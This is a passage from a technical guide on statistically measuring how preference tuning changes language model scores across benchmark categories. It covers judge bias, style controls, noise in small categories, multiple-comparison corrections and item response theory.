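If a developer scored the untuned model with Sonnet 4.5 and the tuned model with Sonnet 4.6, a change of this size could hide a real improvement. If the shift were larger for mathematics than for writing, it would also create an apparent domain effect that converting to logits would not remove. It is safest to score both checkpoints with the same judge version, in one batch. If that is impossible, both versions can score a common set of answers to check for a shift. In Sunkavalli's tests, twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and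 detecting the smallest took about a hundred. Using a judge with downloadable weights avoids unannounced changes by the provider. During the study, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before it could score the English essays.

Halo is the tendency of one overall impression to influence scores on separate criteria, so a polished explanation could raise the mark for correctness. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after removing what the Rasch model explains. The planned comparison gave an average of 0.26 for AI judges and 0.15 for trained people, but the two groups had scored different essays. In a follow-up that used the same essays and criteria for both, the median AI judge showed less halo than either person, at 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. There is therefore no good evidence that AI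 judges are more prone to halo than people. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the median halo among six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16.

### The graded response model

Some judges compress the scale, giving weak answers too much and strong ones too little. Sunkavalli found this in all eleven judges on two of the four sets of English essays, but not on the other two. One severity per judge cannot describe compression, because the Rasch model assumes that every judge's scores respond equally to quality. The graded response model drops that assumption:

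P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is again the quality of the answer. The threshold b_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of at least k. The discrimination, a, is how sharply scores rise with quality. The chance of a score of exactly k is the chance of at least k minus the chance of at least k+1.

If the threshold is 1 and an answer improves from 0.5 to 1.5, its chance of reaching the threshold rises from 27% to 73% with a discrimination of 2, but only from 44% to 56% with a discrimination of 0.5. A judge who discriminates well in writing and poorly in mathematics would therefore show a bigger gain for writing after a uniform improvement. Measuring the gain in logits does not remove this false effect, because the gain in logits is the discrimination multiplied by the change in quality. Detecting it requires a separate discrimination for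 each judge and category, and enough shared answers to estimate them.

The Rasch model needs less data than the graded response model and gives each judge a single severity that is easy to interpret. It can also reveal disordered thresholds, whereas the graded response model forces thresholds into order. A reasonable plan is to start with the Rasch model and its judge-by-category terms, then check whether letting discrimination vary changes the domain effects.

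Choi and colleagues used the graded response model to test seven judges with small changes to the judging prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. No judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion. Choi and colleagues also estimated reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error. On HelpSteer-2, a dataset of chat answers, reliability ranged from 0.77 to 0.89 for complexity, a feature of style, but only from 0.54 to 0.76 for correctness. In a separate test on dialogue, moving from a three-point rating scale to a five-point one improved reliability. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further, so scales finer than five points may add little information.

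### How length and formatting raise scores

Preference tuning often makes answers longer and can change their formatting. Many AI judges reward both length and formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that chat programs display as headings, bold type and lists. The bias score, the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

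Length had a less consistent effect. When one answer was padded to nearly three times the length of the other, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answer. Switching judges may therefore change how much an answer gains from being longer.

Style can matter more in open-ended categories because fewer other things decide the score. A wrong final number usually counts against a mathematics answer however well it is laid out, but career advice has no such number to check. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) estimated how 29 properties of an answer affected people's choices in different types of Chatbot Arena conversation. For advice, people most valued rich information, length and good formatting. Length ranked first for casual conversation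 but outside the top three for creative writing, where people valued novelty most. Knowing that a category is open-ended is therefore not enough to predict the size of the effect.

The same study showed how much adapting to the judge could change a model's MT-Bench score. The often-quoted maximum of 0.59 points was a drop that came from prompting GPT-3.5-Turbo to show the three properties least preferred by the judge, also GPT-3.5-Turbo. Prompting models to show the judge's most preferred properties raised scores by at most 0.37. Training with DPO on the judge's estimated preferences raised Alpaca-7B's score by 0.74, from 5.41 to 6.15, but raised the larger Alpaca-13B's score by only 0.14. These figures cover only first turns and come from judges that are now obsolete. The preferred properties also included freedom from severe errors, so part of the gain may reflect better answers.

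### Controls for style

The usual remedy is to add style to the statistical model. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published rankings that control for answer length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength s and predicts the winner from the difference:

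log odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ · z

The last term adds the style controls. For length, z is based on the difference in token count between the two answers, divided by their total, so 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. The coefficient γ measures how much voters reward length. Length had by far the largest effect of the controls. With all the controls applied, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

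Scale AI applies similar controls to its own users' votes. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. Controlling for markdown moved o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Chatbot Arena's controls to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* By May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site was also correcting some votes for the answer's position and for whether the model came from the same developer as the one that wrote the earlier answers in the conversation.

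Using a single γ for all categories is risky in a study of domain effects. Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it dropped the style controls from its default search ranking while it studied the difference. If length matters more for advice than for mathematics, one average coefficient will correct advice too little and mathematics too much. The remedy is to estimate a separate γ for each category, which requires many more comparisons than MT-Bench's ten questions per category can provide.

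These controls can also remove real improvement. A tuned model may write more because it now shows its reasoning, which makes the answer longer and better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give this example and describe their analysis as observational. The problem is more serious for preference tuning because the tuning itself causes the change in length. A length-controlled effect estimates what tuning would have done if answers had stayed the same length, which differs from its total effect.

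Changing the answers avoids some of these assumptions. An analyst can strip the markdown from both answers and have the judge score them again. Length is harder to equalise without changing content. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits the influence of length by discarding pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one. In a tuning study, however, this filter would drop the prompts where tuning changed length most, and could drop more from some categories than others.

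Better judging instructions help too. Soumik asked judges to score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeated each comparison with the answers swapped. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised agreement with human choices by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the best result was only 71%.

### Is style a bias or part of helpfulness?

The paired answers had identical content, so if headings and bold type add no information, a judge that prefers markdown is biased because it rewards something other than substance. Soumik also compared the judges with two human annotators, who chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only thirty pairs and two annotators, the size of the gap is uncertain, but most of these judges clearly favoured markdown more than the annotators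 did.

The opposing view is that presentation is part of a good answer. Someone repairing a bicycle can follow a numbered list more easily, and a fuller explanation may save a follow-up question. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang accept that people care about an answer's style as well as its content. The votes collected by Scale AI fit this view, but they also show why preferring an answer doesn't prove it is useful. Users favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with more careful thought.

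Whether to adjust for style depends on whether the analyst wants to measure capability or helpfulness. Style is a nuisance when measuring capability, but it belongs in a helpfulness score to the extent that readers value it. An analyst can estimate the domain effects with and without the style terms, then ask people to compare a sample of answers in each category. If people favor the longer, formatted writing answers as much as the judge does, the part of the writing gain due to style is real helpfulness, but if only the judge favors them, it is an artifact of scoring.

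## How far category scores move by chance

Even with an unbiased judge, a model's score changes when the model answers again or when the benchmark contains different questions. This noise is larger in a category of ten questions than in a whole benchmark, but category scores are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counts 363 that report scores for subsets of their questions and 91 that do not.

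### Eight equal gains that look unequal

Suppose tuning raises a model's true score by 0.6 points in all eight MT-Bench categories, on the benchmark's scale of 1 to 10. The change varies from question to question with a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points, because some answers improve a lot and others get worse. The standard error, the typical distance between a category's measured gain and its true gain, is then

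SE = SD / √n = 2 / √10 = 0.63 points

The 95% confidence interval is about ±1.4 points, so a single category can't even show that the gain of 0.6 is real. (The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the familiar 1.96 because the analyst has to estimate the SD from only ten changes.)

Across eight such categories, the highest and lowest measured gains differ by 1.8 points on average. Sorted from highest to lowest, the gains would typically be about 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3. The true gain is the same in every category, but a reader could easily conclude from these scores that tuning greatly improved one subject and damaged another. Computing a domain effect requires subtracting the average gain over all categories, but this only reduces the standard error from 0.63 to 0.59.

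An SD of 2 is realistic for small open models and somewhat pessimistic for stronger ones. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models each answer the MT-Bench questions ten times and split the variance of the scores by source. Their estimates imply that the difference between two models as variable as Qwen 2.5 7B would have an SD of roughly 1.9 to 2.6, depending on how far the same questions are hard for both. For two models like Claude Sonnet 4.6, the range is 1.3 to 1.6. For older models, an analyst can compute the SD directly from the question-level ratings AIMS publishes.

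### The same questions and repeated answers

The example assumes that both checkpoints answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the change on each question because a hard question tends to lower both scores, and subtraction removes the part they share:

Var(change) = Var(before) + Var(after) − 2 Cov(before, after)

If the scores have an SD of 2 both before and after tuning, and a correlation of 0.5, the changes also have an SD of 2. If the tuned model had answered ten different questions, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would rise to 0.89. Pairing thus halves the variance at no cost. (Miller's worked example uses the same correlation but gives a reduction of one third, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

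Some of the remaining noise comes from randomness in generating and scoring the answers. Averaging K answers per question divides the variance from this randomness by K, but doesn't reduce the variance that arises because tuning helps on some questions more than others. The table shows what each design would achieve with ten questions per category, assuming that the variance of 4 in the example consists of 1 from real differences between questions and 3 from randomness.

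| Design | Standard error | 95% interval | Average gap between best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 0.89 | ±1.9 | 2.5 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 0.63 | ±1.4 | 1.8 |
| Same questions, five answers each | 0.40 | ±0.9 | 1.1 |
| Same questions, unlimited answers | 0.32 | ±0.7 | 0.9 |

Only adding questions can improve on the last row. An analyst who cares only about these ten questions can ignore the variation between questions, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, but a claim about mathematics in general must account for it.

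Averaging repeated answers helps most when randomness in the answers is the main source of noise. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, once scores were paired by question, this randomness usually outweighed the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be significant without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

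The benefit may be smaller on MT-Bench. Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance from generating a new answer at 0.27 for Qwen and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 1.53 and 0.39 for the variance between questions. The residual variance was 1.49 for Qwen and 0.83 for Claude. It combines random scoring noise with a judge's stable reactions to particular questions, and repetition reduces only the noise.

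Several shortcuts give a false sense of precision:

- **Lowering the temperature.** This makes answers less random, but it also changes the model's behaviour. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true/false questions. At zero temperature the total variance is the same as before, but now all of it lies between questions, where averaging can't remove it.
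- **Reusing cached answers.** When Anand (2026) repeated judgements for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmark noise, the provider's software at first returned a stored copy 99.8% of the time. The judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.
- **Counting related scores as independent.** An MT-Bench category has twenty turn scores but only ten conversations, so the n in the formula is 10.

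The last mistake can also undermine an attempt to enlarge a category by rewriting its questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school mathematics problem into a template with many versions. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had an SD of 2.7 percentage points between samples. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the SD was 9.2 points, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. By the standard formula, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between versions. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the hundred problems from ten templates give about as much precision as thirteen independent ones.

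### Intervals for small categories

The usual 95% confidence interval, an average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. The example has only ten changes to average, so an interval using 1.96, which would be ±1.2, would contain the true gain about 92% of the time instead of 95%. Even the wider ±1.4 interval assumes that the changes are roughly normal, which is doubtful when several answers already score 9 or 10 before tuning and have almost no room to rise.

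The standard formula for the margin of error fails more obviously on pass/fail scores. In the earlier invented table, the tuned model passed all ten humanities questions. The formula gives that result a margin of error of zero, as though the model could never fail a humanities question. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 72% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rates. For a single model, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores, also fell short of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues argue that each part of a benchmark needs its own analysis. A large-sample formula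 is therefore not justified for a ten-question category of MT-Bench, even though the whole benchmark has 80 questions.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, giving a model before and after RLHF as an example. With few questions, only the Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage. The Bayesian method draws many possible combinations of the two success rates and the correlation between them, weights each by how well it explains the observed passes and failures, and reports the middle 95% of the resulting differences. The result depends on the prior, or starting assumptions. When they deliberately used a wrong prior, coverage was generally still at least as good as with the usual formula.

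### Testing eight categories at once

Testing eight categories at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The chance can differ when tests share data. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated the six comparisons among four equally good models and found at least one false alarm 19% of the time, against 26% for independent tests. Comparing each category with the average of all eight creates only weak dependence, so 34% remains a good approximation.

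The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests, leaving 0.625% for each of eight. In the example, this widens each category's interval from ±1.4 to ±2.2 points. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

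An analyst can also start with an analysis of variance, an overall test of whether the eight average changes differ by more than the variation within categories would produce. If they don't, there is little reason to interpret the category ranking. On real data from six models and 1,497 questions, Mandujano Reyes found significant differences in five of the fifteen pairs of models before correction and in three afterwards.

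Testing only the best category against the worst has the same problem, because the analyst chose them after looking at all eight. For two categories named in advance, a gap of about 1.8 points would be significant. But the best and worst differ by about 1.8 points on average even when all true gains are equal, so this test would give a false alarm about half the time. Tukey's method, which corrects for choosing among all pairs, requires a gap of about 2.8 points.

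A correction has to cover every comparison the analyst made, including those left out of the write-up. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models and highlights the eight differences between neighbours, but corrects for all 36 pairs. In a tuning study, the count should include any other prompts, judges or question groupings the analyst tried before choosing the reported result.

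### Why the weakest category tends to recover

Extreme results are usually followed by less extreme ones, because an extreme result tends to include some luck that does not repeat. This is called regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with very high midterm marks, whose final exam marks are less exceptional on average even though their ability has not dropped.

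A developer might notice that mathematics had the smallest gain, add more mathematics to the preference data, and test again with new questions. In the eight-category example, the smallest measured gain is on average 0.9 points below that category's true gain. The measured gain in mathematics would therefore be about 0.9 points larger on average in the second test, even if the new data did nothing.

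Choosing the category with the lowest score before tuning causes a similar problem. With the split of variance used above, randomness in answers and scoring gives each starting score a standard error of 0.39. If all eight categories were truly equal, the lowest score would be about 0.55 points too low on average, and that category's gain after tuning would be too large by the same amount. On MT-Bench the true category scores differ widely, so chance has less effect on which category scores lowest, and its gain is overstated by less.

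*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends checking how much extreme groups change during periods with no intervention or in a control group. The equivalent here is to run the untuned checkpoint twice. The analyst picks the weakest category from the first run and uses the second run as the baseline for measuring its gain, so bad luck in the first run doesn't inflate the gain.

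The same error can appear in a plot of gains against starting scores, because the starting score is part of both quantities. A category with a low starting score by chance looks weak and appears to gain a lot. In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, a study of training one model on up to 200 languages, Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) check for this error by taking the starting score from a different benchmark.

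Exam boards face a related question when deciding whether to report marks for parts of a test. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposes comparing the error of a subscore with the error of an estimate based on the total score. In the example, the gain on a category's own ten questions is a better estimate of its true gain than the average gain over all eighty only if the SD of true gains across categories is above 0.63 points. When the two are equally accurate, the best simple estimate is halfway between them. A category that appears to gain 1 point more than average would then have an estimated advantage of half a point.

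### Noise from questions and noise from judges

Generalizability theory, another method from educational measurement, divides the variation in scores among sources such as pupils, questions and examiners. It also predicts how reliable an exam would be with more questions or more examiners. Anand applied it to AI judges, using about 350,000 judgements. The 42 systems tested were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. Nine judges each scored the systems' answers three times, from 0 to 5. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set chosen to separate systems well.

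When two systems answer the same questions for the same judges, the overall difficulty of a question and the overall severity of a judge cancel out. The remaining error variance for each system is

error variance = σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sij / (n_i n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i n_j n_r)

- σ²_si measures how much particular questions favour particular systems.
- σ²_sj measures how much particular judges favour particular systems.
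- σ²_sij measures favouritism that depends on the combination of question and judge.
- σ²_e is random variation when a judge scores the same answer again.
- n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of questions, judges and repeated scorings.

More questions shrink every term except the second. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of the systems' average scores (the share of their variance that is not error) therefore approaches a ceiling:

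ceiling = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

Here σ²_s is the variance of the systems' true scores. On MT-Bench the ceiling was 0.600, well below the conventional target of 0.8, but the nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798. In a separate comparison on matched material, replacing Anand's general scoring instructions with MT-Bench's own raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. Reports of reliability should therefore describe the judges and scoring instructions used.

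It also depends on which systems the analyst wants to tell apart. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports different reliabilities for ranking models alone and for ranking models together with the software that runs them as agents. For two checkpoints of one model, the minimum detectable difference is more useful, because it does not depend on how much the other systems in a study vary:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

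With one judge and one scoring, this floor was 0.63 points for 30 MT-Bench questions and 0.54 for all 80, on the 0–5 scale. On MT-Bench's own scale, 0.54 is about 1 point. Anand collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. All 17 were below the floor, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale.

The comparison shows that a typical published MT-Bench gain is too small to establish a general improvement with one judge and one run. The 17 improvements may still be real. The floor includes the chance that a different judge would favour the other system, so a claim about one named judge can be more precise. The scores of two checkpoints of one model probably also vary more similarly across questions and judges than those of Anand's 42 systems did, which would lower the floor for them.

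Asking judges to choose between two answers nearly removed the ceiling. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions, using four judges and both orders of presentation. The ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), so one judge was enough. But the judgments had position bias, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. By comparison, the median gain among 53 published win-rate comparisons was only 7.0 points. Even with the order balanced, 37 of the 53 gains were below the floor of about 10 points for a benchmark the size of Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval 2.

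### The floor for one category

Anand's floors apply to whole benchmarks, but the same formula gives a rough floor for one category, which is the smallest gain detectable in that category taken alone. With ten questions and one judge, the MT-Bench variances give a floor of about 0.86 points on the 0–5 scale, or 1.5 on the benchmark's own scale. For pairwise judging, the floor is about 30 percentage points with ten questions and 11 with the 250 creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0.

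If the judge favours the tuned model equally in every category, that favouritism cancels out and the floor for detecting a domain effect drops to about 1.2 points on MT-Bench's scale. The invented example gives almost the same figure (1.96 times its standard error of 0.59). Both figures use the normal approximation, which makes them slightly too low for so few questions. On the other hand, Anand's questions came from several categories, so some of the variance counted as noise may be real differences in the systems' strengths.

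The cancellation also changes how best to spend a budget. Anand recommends adding judges before adding questions when comparing systems overall, because more questions cannot raise the ceiling. Extra questions do help when measuring a domain effect. With 100 independent questions per category, the floor of 1.2 would fall to about 0.4. But if the judge favours the tuned model more in writing than in mathematics, more questions would only measure that bias more precisely, so several judges are needed too.

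Zhu and colleagues offer a way to use several judges with only one score per answer, by rotating the judges across questions. In a study of domain effects, the same judge should score both checkpoints' answers to a question, and each judge should cover an equal share of every category. With five judges, each would score two of the ten questions in every MT-Bench category.

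## Fitting an item response model to separate difficulty from ability

Item response theory (IRT) models each answer separately instead of averaging over a whole category. It estimates each language model's ability and each item's difficulty, so a small gain on very hard items no longer looks like a small effect of tuning.

### The Rasch, 2PL and 3PL formulas

The three most common IRT models are versions of one formula for the probability that a language model passes an item:

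P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- θ is the language model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty. If c is zero, a model whose ability equals b passes half the time.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply success rises with ability.
- c is the guessing floor, the success rate of a very weak model. It is about 0.25 for a question with four options and near zero for an open question.

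The Rasch model, or 1PL, sets a to 1 and c to 0, so difficulty is the only item parameter. The 2PL model also estimates a, and the 3PL model estimates difficulty, a and c. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three models in this form to multilingual benchmark results.

Suppose a coding item has a difficulty of 1. Under the Rasch model, a language model with ability 1 passes it 50% of the time, and one with ability 2 passes it 73% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, the 73% would rise to 88%. If the item had four options and a discrimination of 1, guessing would raise the two Rasch rates to 62.5% and 80%. Guessing therefore makes the curve flatter as well as higher. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the curve's slope at the difficulty point as a(1 − c)/4.

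Under the Rasch model, the number of items passed contains all the information about ability, so two language models with equal scores on the same items get equal ability estimates. The 2PL model gives more weight to discriminating items, so two language models with the same accuracy can get different estimates (*Position*, 2025). Stanford AIMS Lab contrasts a prescriptive Rasch school, which expects a good test to fit the Rasch model, with a descriptive approach, in which researchers choose whichever formula describes the data.

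The choice also affects what counts as an uneven gain. Under the 2PL model, raising ability by Δθ raises the log-odds of success on item i by a_i · Δθ. If coding items have an average discrimination of 1.5 and writing items 0.75, a one-unit gain in ability adds 1.5 logits in coding and 0.75 in writing, even though tuning had no coding-specific effect. An analyst using the 2PL model should therefore report both the difference in logits and what remains after subtracting a_i · Δθ from each item's gain.

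### Fixing the origin and the unit

Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no prediction. In the 2PL model, doubling every θ and b while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and unit.

The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting a to 1, and setting the average item difficulty to 0 fixes the origin. For other item response models, a common choice is to give the language models' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this by adding a penalty that grows as the mean and standard deviation move away from those values.

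This convention hides any overall gain from tuning if an analyst fits the tuned and untuned groups separately and sets each group's mean ability to zero. Fitting both groups together or holding the item parameters fixed avoids the problem. Published discriminations may also be on a different scale. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply a by 1.702, a traditional constant that brings the logistic curve close to the normal one, so their discrimination of 1 equals 1.702 in the formula above.

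### Equal gains that look unequal

Suppose tuning raises ability by exactly one logit and the Rasch model holds.

| Passed before | Passed after | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | +23 | +1 |
| 90% | 96% | +6 | +1 |
| 5% | 12.5% | +7.5 | +1 |

The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100%, so difficulty alone could make writing appear to gain three times as much as the other subjects in the earlier invented table.

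Converting each category's average score to logits does not fully solve this. For example, two categories could both start at 50%, one because the model has an even chance on every item, and the other because it passes half the items 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. A one-logit gain on every item raises the first category to 73% but the second only to 55%, a gain of 0.21 logits in its average score. Two categories with the same starting score and the same true gain can therefore look very different, and explaining the difference requires item-level results.

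Guessing makes gains look even smaller. On a four-option item with a 5% chance of success without guessing, the observed success rate is 29%, and a one-logit gain raises it to 34%. An analyst who ignored guessing would measure that gain as only 0.26 logits.

Items with success rates near 0% or 100% also provide less information about ability. Under the 2PL model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P). With a discrimination (a) of 1, this is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.0475 at 5%, so it takes about five items at 5% to provide as much information as one at 50%. A category that is too hard therefore gives a less precise estimate of the gain in logits.

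### Does the answer depend on the logit scale?

This assumes that equal steps in logits are equal amounts of improvement, which a critic may reasonably question. Suppose writing rises from 50% to 80% and mathematics from 20% to 40%.

| Scale | Writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +30 | +20 |
| Logits | +1.39 | +0.98 |
| Logarithm of the success rate | +0.47 | +0.69 |

Writing gained more on the first two scales, and mathematics gained more on the third. The third scale is plausible because, if solving a problem takes several independent steps that must all be right, the probabilities of getting each step right multiply, so their logarithms add.

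An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the success rate makes the gains equal. When both success rates rise, such a transformation exists unless the range covered by one gain contains the other's range and extends beyond it. The gains in the table cover separate ranges, so a transformation can make them equal. If writing had risen from 40% to 80% and mathematics from 50% to 60%, writing would have gained more under every increasing transformation.

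This suggests a check that does not rely on logits. If the untuned model passes certain writing and mathematics items equally often, the set with the higher success rate after tuning gained more on any scale. The analyst should choose the items using one run and measure their starting rates in another, or regression to the mean will distort the comparison.

A gain in one domain and a loss in another also remain a gain and a loss under any increasing transformation of the scores. If the probability of success on every item rises with ability, this pattern is evidence against explaining the results by a change in one general ability, whatever the shape of the items' curves. The InstructGPT regressions are evidence of this kind. So is the fall in LiveCodeBench scores during Olmo 3's DPO stage, while scores on three other benchmarks rose, as long as the fall exceeds the noise.

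An average over items can rise in percentage points but fall in logits. If one item rises from 50% to 60% and another falls from 5% to 1%, the average rises by 3 percentage points but falls by 0.62 logits. When a domain contains both gains and losses, the analyst should report the average on both scales.

The main empirical argument for logits is a testable prediction of the Rasch model that the gap in logits between an easy and a hard item should be the same for weak and strong language models. If it is, ability and difficulty are additive in logits, which makes logits a sensible default. This does not prove that a logit is the natural unit of improvement, because replacing θ and b with e^θ and e^b, and rewriting the formula to match, gives identical predictions but turns equal gains in logits into equal ratios. A domain effect that a change of scale could remove should therefore be reported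 as a finding in logits.

### From the response matrix to a fitted model

The data form a response matrix with a row for each language model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for pass or fail. Ratings from 1 to 10 require either a cutoff to convert them to pass or fail or one of the rating-scale models described earlier. If each language model answers each item several times, each cell holds the number of passes. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) models such counts with a binomial distribution. Before fitting the model, it ranks language models by overall success and items by how many attempts succeed, then measures how often the responses break the order that the Rasch model implies.

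Some cells in the response matrix may be empty, since IRT can place language models on one scale even if they answered different items. The analyst must decide whether to treat an unreadable answer as a failure or a missing value, and apply the same rule before and after tuning. If tuning mainly teaches a model to use the required format, counting unreadable answers as failures will raise its estimated ability because its formatting improved.

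An item that every language model passes could have any sufficiently low difficulty, and one that every model fails could have any sufficiently high difficulty, so the data provide no finite estimate for either. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 such items, 8% of their total, along with 137 on which the most common answer was invalid or tied. A tuning study should report the number of dropped items for each category, because if half the mathematics items are dropped, the mathematics result describes only the remaining half.

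Land and Bikel also chose their 114 language models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Near-duplicates add rows to the data but little information. But checkpoints from before and after DPO may well be that similar, so the same filter could discard one model from every matched pair. One solution is to estimate the item parameters from a varied panel of other models, then hold them fixed while estimating the abilities of the pair.

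Adding parameters never worsens a model's fit to existing data, so choosing between models requires a criterion that penalises extra parameters. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 language models. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination across items on all eight. Adding a guessing parameter improved AIC, one such criterion, on only one benchmark. BIC, which penalises parameters more heavily, never favoured anything more complex than the 2PL model.

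The Rasch model is a safer starting point when there are far fewer language models, with c fixed at the chance rate for multiple-choice items. A useful compromise is to estimate one discrimination per category, as Land and Bikel did in the first stage of their analysis. Their estimates ranged from 3.6 to 15, the highest value they allowed. So categories can differ greatly in how sharply they separate models, which matters when interpreting a gain in logits.

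A prior keeps estimates within plausible limits. Without one, the estimated discrimination of an item that perfectly separates strong from weak models is infinite, because a steeper curve always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior for discrimination and a normal prior for the intercept, −ab. They tested these priors by splitting the language models into two random halves and fitting each separately. Without priors, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of refusing harmful requests. Most of their apparently exceptional discrimination was due to chance, another case of regression to the mean. With priors, the top 25 items kept 68% and 76%.

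The choice of software can affect whether a fit works. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested the 2PL model on results from 2,211 language models. The standard R package, mirt, failed to converge on four of six benchmarks, all with more than a thousand items. The Python package py-irt was substantially less accurate than other methods on simulated data. Their own method ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. Convergence warnings matter for a dataset of any size, though speed matters little for MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

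Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) fits a model by drawing many plausible sets of parameter values, and these draws need to be checked. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* monitors whether separate chains of draws agree, how many effectively independent draws they contain, and how often the sampler breaks down. These checks show whether the computation worked, but the formula may still be wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) stresses that item response theory (IRT) assumes a particular curve and, in its usual form, one dominant ability. An analyst can check the curve by grouping language models by ability and comparing each group's predicted and actual pass rates. The assumption of one dominant ability needs separate tests.

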